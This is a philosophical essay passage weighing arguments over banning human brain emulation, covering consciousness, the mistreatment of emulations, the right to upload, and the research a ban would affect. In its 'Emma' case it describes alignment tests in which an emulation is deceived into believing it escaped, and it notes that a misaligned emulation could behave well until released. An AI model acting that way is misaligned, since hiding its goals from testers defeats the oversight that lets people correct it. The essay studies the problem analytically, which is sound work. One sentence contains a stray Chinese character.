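Agar's argument about power applies whether or not uploads have experiences, but two other arguments for prohibition depend on that question. One is that if uploads are not conscious, a world they took over might contain no experience at all. The other is that if uploads are conscious, the people who make, test and correct them are doing these things to beings who experience them.

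### A world with nobody in it

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives the first argument in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, a 2022 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks a machine could behave as cleverly as any person without being conscious, and he calls such machines Chinese Rooms, after Searle's thought experiment. If they replaced humans, the result would be "the extinction of the light of consciousness from the universe". Hoel thinks uploaded brains could be Chinese Rooms too, and he concludes that anyone who cares about an ethical future "should work directly to prevent their creation". His argument extends the risk in Searle's Wager from one person's life to the future of people who never agreed to take it.

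His main evidence about uploads is integrated information theory, which he helped develop with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Roughly, the theory holds that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Under this theory, a computer's consciousness depends on the physical causes in its hardware, whatever program it runs. Neurons in a brain act directly on one another. In an ordinary computer, an emulated neuron is a set of numbers that a processor fetches from memory, updates and stores again, and the chip's wiring stays the same whichever brain the program describes. An emulation could therefore match a brain's behaviour without integrating information in the way the theory requires.

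The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think the case for the theory is weak. They also note that it arguably leaves room for conscious machines with unconventional hardware, such as chips whose physical connections resemble a brain's. Someone who accepted the theory would then have reason to regulate the hardware uploads run on, but less reason to ban uploads. Hoel's own wording allows for this, since he says that an AI may lack consciousness "depending on implementation" and claims in a footnote only that AIs can be Chinese Rooms and "perhaps likely will be".

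He also cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18 percent of philosophers thought that the Chinese Room understands Chinese. Bradley and Saad cite the same survey's finding that about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in some future AI systems, while 22 percent rejected or leaned against it. The two results are compatible, because an emulation is supposed to reproduce what happens inside a speaker's head, and a rule book for conversation doesn't.

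The same difference weakens another of Hoel's arguments. He and Johannes Kleiner published a proof that no experiment could count against the view that anything that behaves as if it is conscious is conscious, because that view rules out any mismatch between behaviour and consciousness in advance. But a theory that ties consciousness to a system's internal processes instead of its behaviour can deny consciousness to a rule book while granting it to an upload.

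### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers holds a theory of that kind. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. To argue that an upload would be conscious, he imagines someone who undergoes gradual uploading, with each part of the brain replaced by an artificial one that sends the same signals at the same moments. The person therefore behaves as before at every stage, and still says that they are conscious when their brain is entirely electronic.

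Their consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded away or remained throughout. If it vanished suddenly, a single replacement took them from a full mental life to none. Chalmers splits that replacement into ten or more smaller ones and asks the same question of those. Repeating this eventually shows that either the loss was gradual or a whole mind depended on one minute part of one neuron. He finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

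If consciousness faded as the brain was replaced piece by piece, the patient would at some point see only in black and white, for example, yet still describe colours correctly and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person whose mind works normally could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. An upload made by scanning a brain would have the same organisation as one made piece by piece, so it would be conscious too.

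A defender of integrated information theory can reply that the patient's experience does fade, because the theory already allows experience to change while behaviour stays the same. Some people who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, so it is possible to be badly wrong about one's own experience. But people with this condition also walk into furniture, whereas the patient in the thought experiment makes no mistakes. The argument makes the fading hypothesis look strange but doesn't refute it.

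Chalmers also assumes that perfect working duplicates of the brain's parts are possible. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) summarises a critique by Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that converting signals between electrical and chemical form might itself give rise to consciousness. If so, a model of whole neurons would leave out what produces consciousness. The first human uploads would also not be perfect duplicates at any level, because much of their activity would be inferred from the wiring of a dead brain. Chalmers's argument therefore gives good grounds for expecting a very faithful emulation to be conscious, but much weaker grounds for expecting a crude one to be.

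Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question, since a faithful copy of a person who says "I am conscious" will say it too. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly electronic brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. But people would be just as convinced if these friends and relatives felt nothing. This is the most worrying version of Hoel's scenario, in which families replace themselves with machines that feel nothing and never see a sign that anything is wrong.

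Even so, the catastrophe would occur only if uploads replaced nearly everyone. Creating one unconscious upload would not end anyone's consciousness unless the process killed someone. Limits on copying, or protection for a large biological population, would address the danger more directly than a ban on all human emulations.

### What happens to Emma

Bradley and Saad start from the opposite possibility, in a story set in 2080, when scientific evidence strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would be conscious. A company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is now building a human emulation, Emma, from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Since an emulation with the wrong goals could endanger humanity, OpenMind also has to align Emma, which means giving her goals that match human values and checking that she keeps them.

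Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits along the way, which fall roughly as follows.

| Stage | What OpenMind does | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Runs the averaged brain for the equivalent of several million years until its activity resembles dreaming or psychosis, then for about a million more until it is coherent | Creating somebody for use while foreseeing the harm; destroying failed versions; causing suffering |
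| Safety tests | Watches her in virtual worlds, lets her believe she has escaped, and offers her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies; after a wrong choice, erases her memory and adjusts her brain | Deception; surveillance; confinement |
| Preparation for work | Resets her instead of letting her sleep or decline, starts her in the mood of someone back from holiday, and makes copies that last for one small task | Exploitation; destruction of copies |
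| Correction of values | Links unwanted thoughts with fear or stress until she stops having them, tests her under betrayal and bereavement, and makes her averse to examining her own values | Suffering; brainwashing; stunting her abilities |
| Release | Rents her out, tests groups of copies for conspiracies, then sells her widely, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes | Exploitation; denying her any political voice; exposing her to cruel owners |

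Some of these wrongs would be hard to avoid. An emulation with dangerous goals has reason to behave well until it is released, so to learn what Emma would do when free, her makers must convince her that she is free already. They cannot easily excuse the deletions as self-defence, because the early versions threaten nobody and OpenMind knowingly created the danger. Emma might also suffer in ways that no human can experience or imagine, so a company that avoided all ten wrongs would still have to show that it had not committed others.

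Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they can answer the objections. They do not say that ethical alignment is impossible, or that most emulations would be treated like Emma.

The story's scale requires far more computing power than the first developers of a human emulation would have. Correcting Emma's values takes about 10 million years of her experience in just under two calendar years, which would require roughly five million copies running at human speed, or fewer copies running faster. But the objections are about what happens to each Emma, so they would apply even if there were only one.

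The case also does not require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. OpenMind's last round of tests involves about 10 billion years of experience, so even a 1 percent chance gives an expected total of 100 million years of human life under this treatment. For readers who distrust this kind of calculation, they add that nobody would let an airline impose such a risk on its passengers.

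### Replies on OpenMind's behalf

OpenMind could say that Emma's only alternative was never to exist, and that her life is good on balance, especially if OpenMind gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit does not usually cancel a wrong. Helping a colleague get a pay rise, for example, does not make it acceptable to punch her later. Giving the finished Emma pleasure also does not benefit the versions that OpenMind deleted while developing her.

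A second defence is that a less scrupulous company would otherwise develop the technology first. If every company reasons this way, they create the race that each of them fears. This weakens the defence, but it still has some force because a company that stops alone may not slow the others at all. The defence is therefore an argument for a rule that binds every developer, such as a ban.

OpenMind might also try to make Emma want everything that happens to her. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious space probe whose makers gave it a joyful longing to dive into the sun. OpenMind cannot give Emma such a wish at the start, because she gets her values from the long and painful training. Schwitzgebel objects to the aim itself in a 2025 draft, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*.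 He argues that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests ahead of other people's goals, so a person whose makers could guarantee that this never happened would lack the self-respect that persons should have.

A better reply is that Emma, unlike an upload, is not a copy of anybody. An upload of an adult would already have that adult's values and years of practice at living among other people, so nobody would have to train these into it. At human speed it would be about as dangerous as the volunteer, so its makers would have little reason to deceive or reshape it. The volunteer could also agree in advance to confinement and monitoring, as people do for quarantine or a drug trial, whereas OpenMind could not ask Emma's permission for the process that produced her. It is doubtful whether a volunteer's consent could bind a copy that may be a different person, so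 the upload would at least need a way to withdraw that consent.

This reply does not cover the failed attempts. Modellers would probably have to run the first human emulation, find it confused or in pain, change something and run it again, perhaps many times. Those versions could not meaningfully give or withdraw consent. Emma's case is therefore strong against developing the first working human upload. It is also strong against copying and reshaping uploads for sale, but much weaker against a competent upload that is made by a proven method and runs at human speed.

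### Proposals to wait

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that evolution has already filled the world with suffering, and that a small number of scientists and officials could cause this to happen again in machines. Nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that would apply to any kind of hardware. He thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes his earlier comparison of the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered with mental deficits for research.

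Metzinger would end the ban early or extend it as knowledge improved. To guide the research, he sets out four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own.
- Some of its states are ones that it wants to end.
- It cannot experience those states as mere representations, so it cannot distance itself from them.

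Engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these four conditions. This may work for designed AI, but it is of little use for uploads, because human beings meet all four conditions and an emulation is meant to copy a human being. An upload with no sense of self, or with no state that it wanted to escape, would hardly be the person who volunteered. Metzinger also warns that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

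His ban would cover running a human emulation, and therefore speeding up, copying or enhancing one. It would also cover much animal emulation, since a mouse may well be conscious, but not most brain mapping. The Allen Institute suggests that human brain simulation is still a few decades away. If so, a ban until 2050 would restrict animal emulation and designed AI for most of its term, and might expire just as human uploading became possible.

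Bradley and Saad suggest an open-ended moratorium on emulations and deep-learning systems more advanced than today's leading models, at least until there is an adequate plan for both aligning them and treating them ethically. Human emulation and its enhancement would have to wait, but brain mapping and the emulation of simple animals could probably continue. They admit that such a halt may be unrealistic. Their milder proposals are narrower bans on designs that show signs of consciousness, more research, legal protections, and a tax on using a machine in ways that would be mistreatment if it had moral interests.

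Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, asks what people would owe to a machine that might reasonably count as a person and might equally reasonably fall far short. If society denies such machines rights, it may be committing the equivalent of slavery and murder, but if it grants them full rights, it may sacrifice real people for things with no interests worth the sacrifice.

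Compromises between full rights and none don't solve the problem of how to treat machines that might be persons. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines machines that each have a 15 percent chance of being persons. If they had full equality with humans, a rescuer who could save either two of them or one human would have to save the two machines. If each counted for 15 percent of a human, the rescuer would save one human over six machines but not over seven, and the machines would still be badly oppressed if they really were persons. He thinks the least bad arrangement might be to grant them some rights, such as free speech and protection from assault, but not others, such as the right to vote or reproduce. He would still rather that nobody created such beings "unless it's truly necessary".

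His general rule, as quoted in *AI systems must not confuse users*, is to "Avoid creating AI systems whose moral standing is unclear." Developers should either make things that clearly lack consciousness or "go all the way" to beings that clearly deserve moral consideration. Creating a human upload would break this rule for as long as serious theories deny that computers can be conscious. So would creating an emulated mouse, whose moral standing would be unclear even though nobody would call it a person. The rule does not cover mapping. If scientists showed that human uploads were conscious, the rule would allow laboratories to create them with full rights.

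### Protection instead of prohibition

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, would let the work go ahead under rules. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated mouse may have the same mental properties as a real one and treat it accordingly. Pinching its simulated tail would need as much justification as pinching a real tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

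For emulated people, Sandberg recommends strict privacy and legal protection, or even ownership, of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Gizmodo reports that he also asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so it can keep up with the people it knows. He accepts that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. If it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch the emulation off. MercatorNet quotes his warning that this could leave a large number of emulation "patients".

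These rules would greatly improve Emma's treatment if people obeyed them. Chomanski doubts that they would, because the officials enforcing them would be no more reliable than the scientists. He opposes a ban, which he thinks could create black markets. Instead, he suggests that emulations could pay competing agencies to protect them, and move to another agency or country if one failed them. That might work for an upload that earns a salary and is able to leave, but it wouldn't help a confused early version or a mouse. For animals, Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

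Sandberg also thinks that waiting keeps researchers from learning whether software can suffer. To find out, he told Live Science, "We have to build these systems", including a human emulation that could be asked how it feels. But its answer would do little to settle the question, because on Chalmers's own assumptions a faithful copy would report pain or pleasure just as the original would, whether or not it felt any.

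### Holding both arguments at once

Somebody who is unsure whether uploads would be conscious can accept both arguments without contradiction. Let p be the probability that they would be, L the loss if unconscious uploads replaced humanity, and M the harm of mistreating conscious ones. The expected harm is then

(1 − p)L + pM

New evidence about consciousness reduces one term and increases the other. At p = 0.8, there is a 20% chance that a world of uploads would have no conscious inhabitants and an 80% chance that Emma is conscious. Only policy can reduce both terms, by limiting how far uploads could replace humans and by improving how people treat uploads.

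These policies conflict. Treating uploads well means letting them own property, vote and perhaps copy themselves, but if they are unconscious, each of those freedoms makes the empty world more likely. Preventing that world means confining uploads and limiting their numbers and influence, which are some of the wrongs in Emma's story. Once a government had created uploads, it would have to choose between these dangers without knowing which was real, and it could not simply delete beings that might be persons. Waiting would avoid this choice, so the two arguments together make a better case for delay than either does alone.

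These doubts do not justify a permanent ban. The objections to Emma's treatment would no longer apply if developers could perfect emulation without damaging minds along the way, and if the law then protected uploads as it protects people. Neither step requires a theory of consciousness. The danger of an empty world would end if scientists found such a theory and it showed that uploads were conscious. That may never happen, so a moratorium that waited for proof of consciousness could become permanent by default. A moratorium could instead last until there were safer methods, secure legal protection and a dependable limit on numbers, which are conditions that people could meet.

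A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold after those improvements. The philosopher Pruss (2026) offers one that applies to human-like AI whether or not it is a person. If it is not a person, Pruss argues, it blurs the moral line between persons and things. If it is a person, its makers have created it for their own purpose, which is wrong even if that purpose is for it to live freely. They have also fixed its basic aims in life, which nobody has a right to do to another person. This last objection mostly does not apply to uploads, because their aims come from the person who was copied. The objection about purposes is too broad, because it would also condemn parents who have children for reasons of their own, and few people think that this alone wrongs the child.

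Hoel also has a reason that does not depend on consciousness. He thinks being human is valuable in itself, and he would judge any future by whether its inhabitants could still appreciate Shakespeare. A conscious upload of someone who loved *Hamlet* would pass that test at first, and would fail it only if later changes to its mind made it too different from the person it had been.

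## The case against a ban: survival, liberty and beneficial research

Some people oppose a ban because they want to upload, and some of them see it as their only chance of escaping death. Some opponents also claim a general right to alter one's own body and mind. Others have no interest in uploading but fear that a ban would delay brain research that is useful for other reasons.

### Hayworth's cure for death

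In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) tells of a man with a bulging artery too deep in his brain for ordinary surgery to reach. His doctor offers to cool him to 10°C and stop his heart for an hour while surgeons repair the artery. At that temperature his neurons would stop signalling. The man has read that the self arises from activity in the brain, so he doubts he would wake up as himself. He refuses the operation and dies when the artery bursts. Years later, when the operation has proved a success, his son concludes that bad philosophy killed him.

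Surgeons have used this operation occasionally since the late 1950s, and Hayworth refers to hundreds of reports of patients who went on to live normal lives. A person can therefore survive a complete halt in communication between neurons. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 paper, adds the example of avalanche survivors, whose brain activity can also stop in the cold without loss of long-term memories or personality. On this evidence, the information that matters is in the brain's structure.

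There is a little evidence that such information can also survive long-term storage. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, published in 2026, describes worms that still showed learned behaviour after researchers preserved them at very low temperatures and revived them. But one of the paper's authors ran that experiment, nobody else has repeated it, and a worm has only about 300 neurons. The paper leaves open whether structure alone would preserve a human's memories and identity.

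Hayworth expects the answer to be yes, and imagines a woman who walks into a hospital in 2110 to have her mind uploaded. Surgeons fix her brain with chemicals and replace the water in it with resin, which hardens in an oven. Machines slice and scan the brain, and a computer runs a model built from the scans in a robot body. After some weeks of practice with her new limbs, she goes home to her family.

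He thinks people alive today could benefit too, because only the first step, preserving the brain in resin, has to happen before or very soon after they die. The preserved brain would not change for thousands of years, so it could be stored until somebody learned to upload it.

### Whether the copy would be the patient

Hayworth distinguishes two selves to argue that the woman in the robot body is the same woman. The point-of-view self is whatever a person is experiencing at a given moment. The memory self is the store of facts, episodes, skills and habits of perception that build up in the brain over a lifetime.

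He argues that only the memory self makes one person different from another. Two people who take turns standing in the same corner of a room see almost the same thing, and one person's happiness is more like another's happiness than their own sadness. The point-of-view self is also bad at noticing when part of the memory self has gone. Someone who lost the ability to understand speech because of a stroke while hiking alone might not find out until they got home and somebody spoke to them. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage destroyed his memories of his own life, repeatedly wrote in his notebook that he was conscious for the first time, yet he behaved normally while playing the piano.

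People feel that their whole identity is present at every moment. Hayworth compares this to the feeling of seeing everything in view sharply, though the eye picks up fine detail only in a small central area. The rest seems clear because a person can look at any part of it almost instantly, and memories seem present because a person can recall them just as quickly. An upload with the same memories would have the same feeling of being that person, and Hayworth concludes that it would be. He accepts that there could then be several of that person at once.

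Hayworth tests this on an imaginary volunteer called John. A researcher plans to copy John perfectly and then stick a pin into one of the two Johns. Before the copying, John says it doesn't matter which one gets the pin, because he sees no important difference between them. Afterward, the John picked for the pin is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth thinks John's original answer was right, and that evolution left people with an illogical attachment to one body because nobody ever had more than one to protect.

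The story supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The John who is about to feel the pin has a reason for fear that the other lacks, since only he will feel it. Two people can each have a pain exactly like the other's, so similar experiences cannot show that there is only one person. Hayworth also lets people identify only with their memories or with a point of view so common that everyone shares it, and he thinks personal death means nothing if they choose the second. Many people would choose neither and say that they are one particular living brain. The patient in the cold operation wakes up with the same brain, but the woman in 2110 has lost hers.

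Hayworth's argument against a ban doesn't depend on winning this dispute. He grants that science can only establish facts, and that people must decide for themselves what to count as their true self. He claims the same right to upload as to "any surgical procedure that could save my life". As Sandberg notes in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, most societies accept that terminally ill people may try radical, unproven treatments, because they have nothing to lose. A dying patient who agrees with Hayworth is in that position. Unless legislators are sure that Hayworth is wrong, they can't say that a ban takes nothing from such patients.

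### What practitioners and scientists expect

Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people in the hope that later technology will revive them. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 people who work in the field to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did so between April and June 2025. One question asked whether a whole brain emulation of themselves, done as well as possible, would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience:

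| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards thinking it would | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards thinking it would not | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

Of the respondents, 73 percent at least leaned towards revival and 23 percent leaned against it. There were so few respondents that one changed answer would move either figure by nearly five points. McKenzie and colleagues recruited through their own networks and a biostasis conference, and they warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists. That makes it more surprising that almost a quarter doubted a perfect emulation would bring them back. Philosophers are more doubtful. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, about 40 percent of philosophers thought that a teletransporter, which destroys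 a person and builds a replica elsewhere, would kill its user, while 35 percent thought the user would survive.

One respondent noted that asking the emulation would not settle the matter, since a faithful copy of a sceptic would still have doubts.

The practitioners also estimated the probability that emulation could ever work for people whom biostasis organisations had preserved by 2025. Their average estimate was 62 percent, compared with 53 percent for molecular nanotechnology, which would rebuild a preserved body molecule by molecule, and 23 percent for more conventional cell repair. If they are right, a ban on emulation would remove the most likely way of reviving preserved people, but not the only one.

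Scientists outside the field are less hopeful but do not dismiss the idea. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. The respondents gave a median probability of about 40 percent that the structure of a well-preserved brain would, in theory, be enough to create an emulation.

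Respondents also gave a median estimate of 41 percent that anybody could in theory decode some memories from such a brain, but their answers split into two groups, clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited took part, and people who found the subject silly may have been less likely to reply. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports a similar survey of more than 300 American doctors. They gave a median estimate of 25.5 percent that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival.

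These figures do not support Hayworth's claim that current neuroscience "unequivocally" backs uploading, but they do suggest that the chance of survival is too large for a legislator to treat as zero. Many patients would want a treatment with a 25 percent chance of saving them from otherwise certain death.

The neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation was around 2125, much later than the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades. If the neuroscientists are right, a moratorium until 2050 would not reduce the chance of revival for people already in storage, provided that preservation stayed legal. A permanent ban would remove whatever chance emulation gave them. But few people are in storage. Costandi puts the number at the Cryonics Institute, one of the older American providers, at just over 250. For nearly everyone else, a delay that lasted beyond their deaths would be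 as final as a permanent ban.

Survival requires much less than most advocates of uploading want. One upload that runs at human speed, with human abilities, would be enough for Hayworth's patient. The survival argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban on running any human emulation (target 3 in the earlier list), but a very weak objection to a ban on speeding up, copying or enhancing one (target 4). Backup copies are an exception, because someone who uploads to escape death will want a stored copy in case the computer fails. A law against copying would therefore need to distinguish keeping a copy from running it alongside the original.

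### The right to alter oneself

Sandberg has also written the best-known argument from liberty. *Morphological Freedom* (2013), an essay that began as a talk in 2001, defends a right to modify oneself according to one's own desires. Sandberg derives this right from others that most people already accept. He argues that a right to life is worth little without a right to seek happiness. People disagree about what makes them happy, so they need the freedom to act on their own ideas of it. That freedom is worth little to someone whose body someone else controls, so people must also have a right to their own bodies, including a right to change them.

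Sandberg extends the right to the mind because people think with their brains, so stopping someone from changing their brain also stops them from reaching the thoughts and states of mind that the change would have made possible. The Transhumanist Declaration, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), names uploading as one of the ways people should be free to preserve themselves.

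Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that other people must not interfere but have no duty to help. It also protects people who want to stay as they are. Sandberg worries mainly about coercion, and he imagines a health official who tries to save money by pressing disabled people to accept cures they don't want. He argues that people who make bad choices about their own bodies mostly harm themselves, while a government that makes a bad choice for everybody harms a whole society.

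It is less clear whether this right covers making a second being. Gradual uploading is the easiest case, since it makes many small changes to one person's brain, each resembling an implant. Whether the right covers destructive uploading depends on whether the upload is the same person as the patient, which Hayworth and his critics dispute. If it is, the procedure is a drastic change to one person. Otherwise, the patient would need both a right to die and a right to create a new person.

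A right over one's own body supports non-destructive uploading least well, because the procedure leaves the volunteer unchanged and creates somebody else. The right covers being scanned, but it can hardly cover starting a mind with experiences and interests of its own. That is more like having a child, and societies limit what parents may do to their children. Sandberg confines his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside difficult cases such as "pre-persons", but an upload cannot consent to anything before it exists.

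If an upload were a person, it would have morphological freedom too, which complicates a ban on target 4. Making itself faster or more intelligent would alter its own mind, so a law against enhancement would restrict the freedom that Sandberg defends. Running a second copy, however, would again create another being. The argument from liberty therefore counts against a ban on enhancement, the ban Agar most wants, but gives little protection to copying, which may be the quicker way for uploads to gain power.

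The argument then depends on how far other people's interests can limit the right. In the 2013 essay, Sandberg says that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule morphological freedom. Critics such as Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, object that such an absolute position could endanger future generations. In his later chapter, Sandberg says that a person's other moral duties limit the liberty. This more moderate position is easier to defend, but it is open to Agar's reply that nobody is free to enhance themselves in ways that endanger others.

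Sandberg's claim that individual mistakes stay small is also more plausible for tattoos and implants than for uploads. One badly judged upload could be copied a million times, or gain enough influence to affect people who had never heard of it.

He answers the fear that enhancement will divide society into haves and have-nots by arguing that technology gets cheaper relative to wages and now spreads from rich to poor in much less than a human generation. But an upload running at ten times human speed would live through 250 years in a 25-year human generation.

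The later chapter also cites a survey of students' willingness to enhance themselves. Between 35 and 54 percent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory and mathematical ability, but only 13 percent would enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness. Sandberg takes this as a sign that people want to remain who they are. The result is less comforting for anyone who shares Agar's worry, because a society that left enhancement to individual choice might get much cleverer people who were no kinder.

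### What the necessary research is already producing

Uploading depends on brain imaging, connectomics and neural modelling. Gradual uploading would also require neural prostheses, devices that perform some of the nervous system's functions. Scientists pursue all four mainly for other purposes, and each has produced something useful since the start of 2025.

The MICrONS consortium, whose results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced up the same cubic millimetre of tissue and mapped its connections. The researchers found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, which had been hard to check beyond short distances. They also trained an artificial neural network, a simulation of the neurons rather than an emulation, on recordings from several mice.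 With a little data from a new mouse, it could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to kinds of images that were not in the training data.

The same equipment is useful well beyond the brain. Neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan to use the method across biology. Heilbronner (2025) explains in *Mapping and Modulating the Human Brain* that a lack of technology, not a lack of interest, has prevented a full map of the human brain's connections.

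Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system on a single graphics processor. The field also has its first standard tests of how well a model predicts an animal's future brain activity from its wiring and past activity. They add that some clinicians hope to use emulations to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness more quickly and cheaply than in living subjects. The objections to Emma's treatment would apply to human emulations used this way, since an emulation accurate enough to show whether a drug relieves depression might itself be depressed.

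Neural prostheses offer the clearest medical benefit. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), by Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, describes a man who had lost intelligible speech to the nerve disease ALS. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned the signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly. Listeners understood nearly 60 percent of the words, compared with 4 percent when he spoke without the system. He could also stress a word, ask a question by raising his pitch and sing short melodies.

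The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* treats cochlear and retinal implants as very small parts of a person that already run as technology. The comparison with uploading is a stretch, because these implants carry signals into the nervous system and do not store memories. Still, a loosely worded law against replacing parts of the mind with machines could alarm makers of ordinary medical devices.

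According to ATP-Bio's *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking*, the most immediate benefit of research into better low-temperature storage will be banks of organs and tissues for transplant.

How much of this work a ban would stop depends on its target. The table takes each target alone:

| Work | 1. Scanning and mapping | 2. Animal emulation | 3. Running a human emulation | 4. Speeding up, copying or enhancing one |
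|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | Stops at the level of single connections; hospital scans could continue | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Connectomics | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Neural modelling | Continues, but without new maps | Faithful models of whole animal brains stop; partial models and simulations continue | Only faithful models of a whole human brain stop | Continues, including one human emulation at human speed |
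| Neural prostheses | Continue, with less knowledge of the circuits they connect to | Continue | Continue until they replace a large part of the brain | Continue |

### Baum's weighing of benefits and risks

In 2016, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether society should slow down research on mind uploading. His Scientific American essay, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, responds to the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy dominated by uploads. Baum warns that uploads might not be conscious and might leave biological people without an income. He is also unsure whether they would manage threats such as nuclear war better than humans do, or create new ones. He notes that Hanson expects them to live in a few giant cities, which a handful of bombs could destroy.

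Baum thinks there is a case for holding off on neuroscience and imaging until people understand uploading better, because nobody can yet tell whether it would be good or bad on balance. But he points out that neuroscience also advances medicine and AI, and that imaging helps with medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection. He judges that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks, but accepts that governments may eventually have to restrict some lines of research.

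His judgment about timing is sensible. He estimated that uploading was decades or centuries away, and a patient who needs treatment now should not have to wait for philosophers to settle a question about the distant future. But one of the benefits he cites, the help that neuroscience gives to AI, is less convincing now, because people who fear superintelligence may count it as a harm.

Baum also weighs whole fields, while a legislator could restrict much smaller parts of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain emulation field has probably no more than 5,000 people, even counting overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Restricting only the few hundred specialists who work directly on brain emulation would sacrifice far less than restricting all imaging. It might also prevent more of the danger per person affected, because they are the ones trying to make a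 brain run on a computer.

### Whether a narrow ban would stay narrow

A prohibitionist can accept nearly all of the research objection and still argue for a ban on running human emulations. Researchers can map a mouse brain, restore speech or predict how a neuron responds to a video without running one. As the table shows, a ban on target 3 would allow all the work behind today's results, and a ban on target 4 would forbid even less.

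Opponents answer that a law can stop more research than it forbids. Scientists who are unsure what is illegal may也avoid legal work too, and the universities and investors who fund them may do the same. For instance, a rule against "emulating a human mind" might worry a team that wanted to model one region of the human cortex in detail, even if no court would convict them.

Embryonic stem cell research in the United States gives some evidence for this. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines. Work on newer lines remained legal with private or state money, but laboratories had to keep it separate from anything federal grants had paid for. *Growing Stem Cells*, by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), used citations to key papers to estimate that American scientists produced 35 to 40 percent less research than they otherwise would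 have. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led a recovery.

The shortfall was partly due to a lack of money, so caution alone would have deterred less research. A later episode comes closer to the opponents' point. In August 2010 a federal judge halted the funding, and an appeals court suspended the order within three weeks. Aaron Levine's *Policy Uncertainty and the Conduct of Stem Cell Research* (2011) surveyed American stem cell scientists and found that the uncertainty had also disrupted the work of those who did not use embryonic cells.

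Both episodes concerned grants, whereas a ban on uploading would presumably carry criminal penalties. Those could frighten people more, but a ban could also leave lawful research fully funded, unlike the 2001 policy. The recovery after 2003 suggests that researchers adapt once they know the rules. The evidence is therefore much stronger against a vague or changeable ban than against a precise one. But a precise ban is harder to write for uploading than for stem cells, because nobody can say exactly when a brain model becomes a human emulation.

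Opponents also reply that every permitted step brings the forbidden one closer. Researchers plan to work in stages, starting with small animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect success there to help justify large investments in mammals. A ban on target 3 would let that whole programme continue. By the time it reached the legal limit, laboratories might have everything but permission to upload a human.

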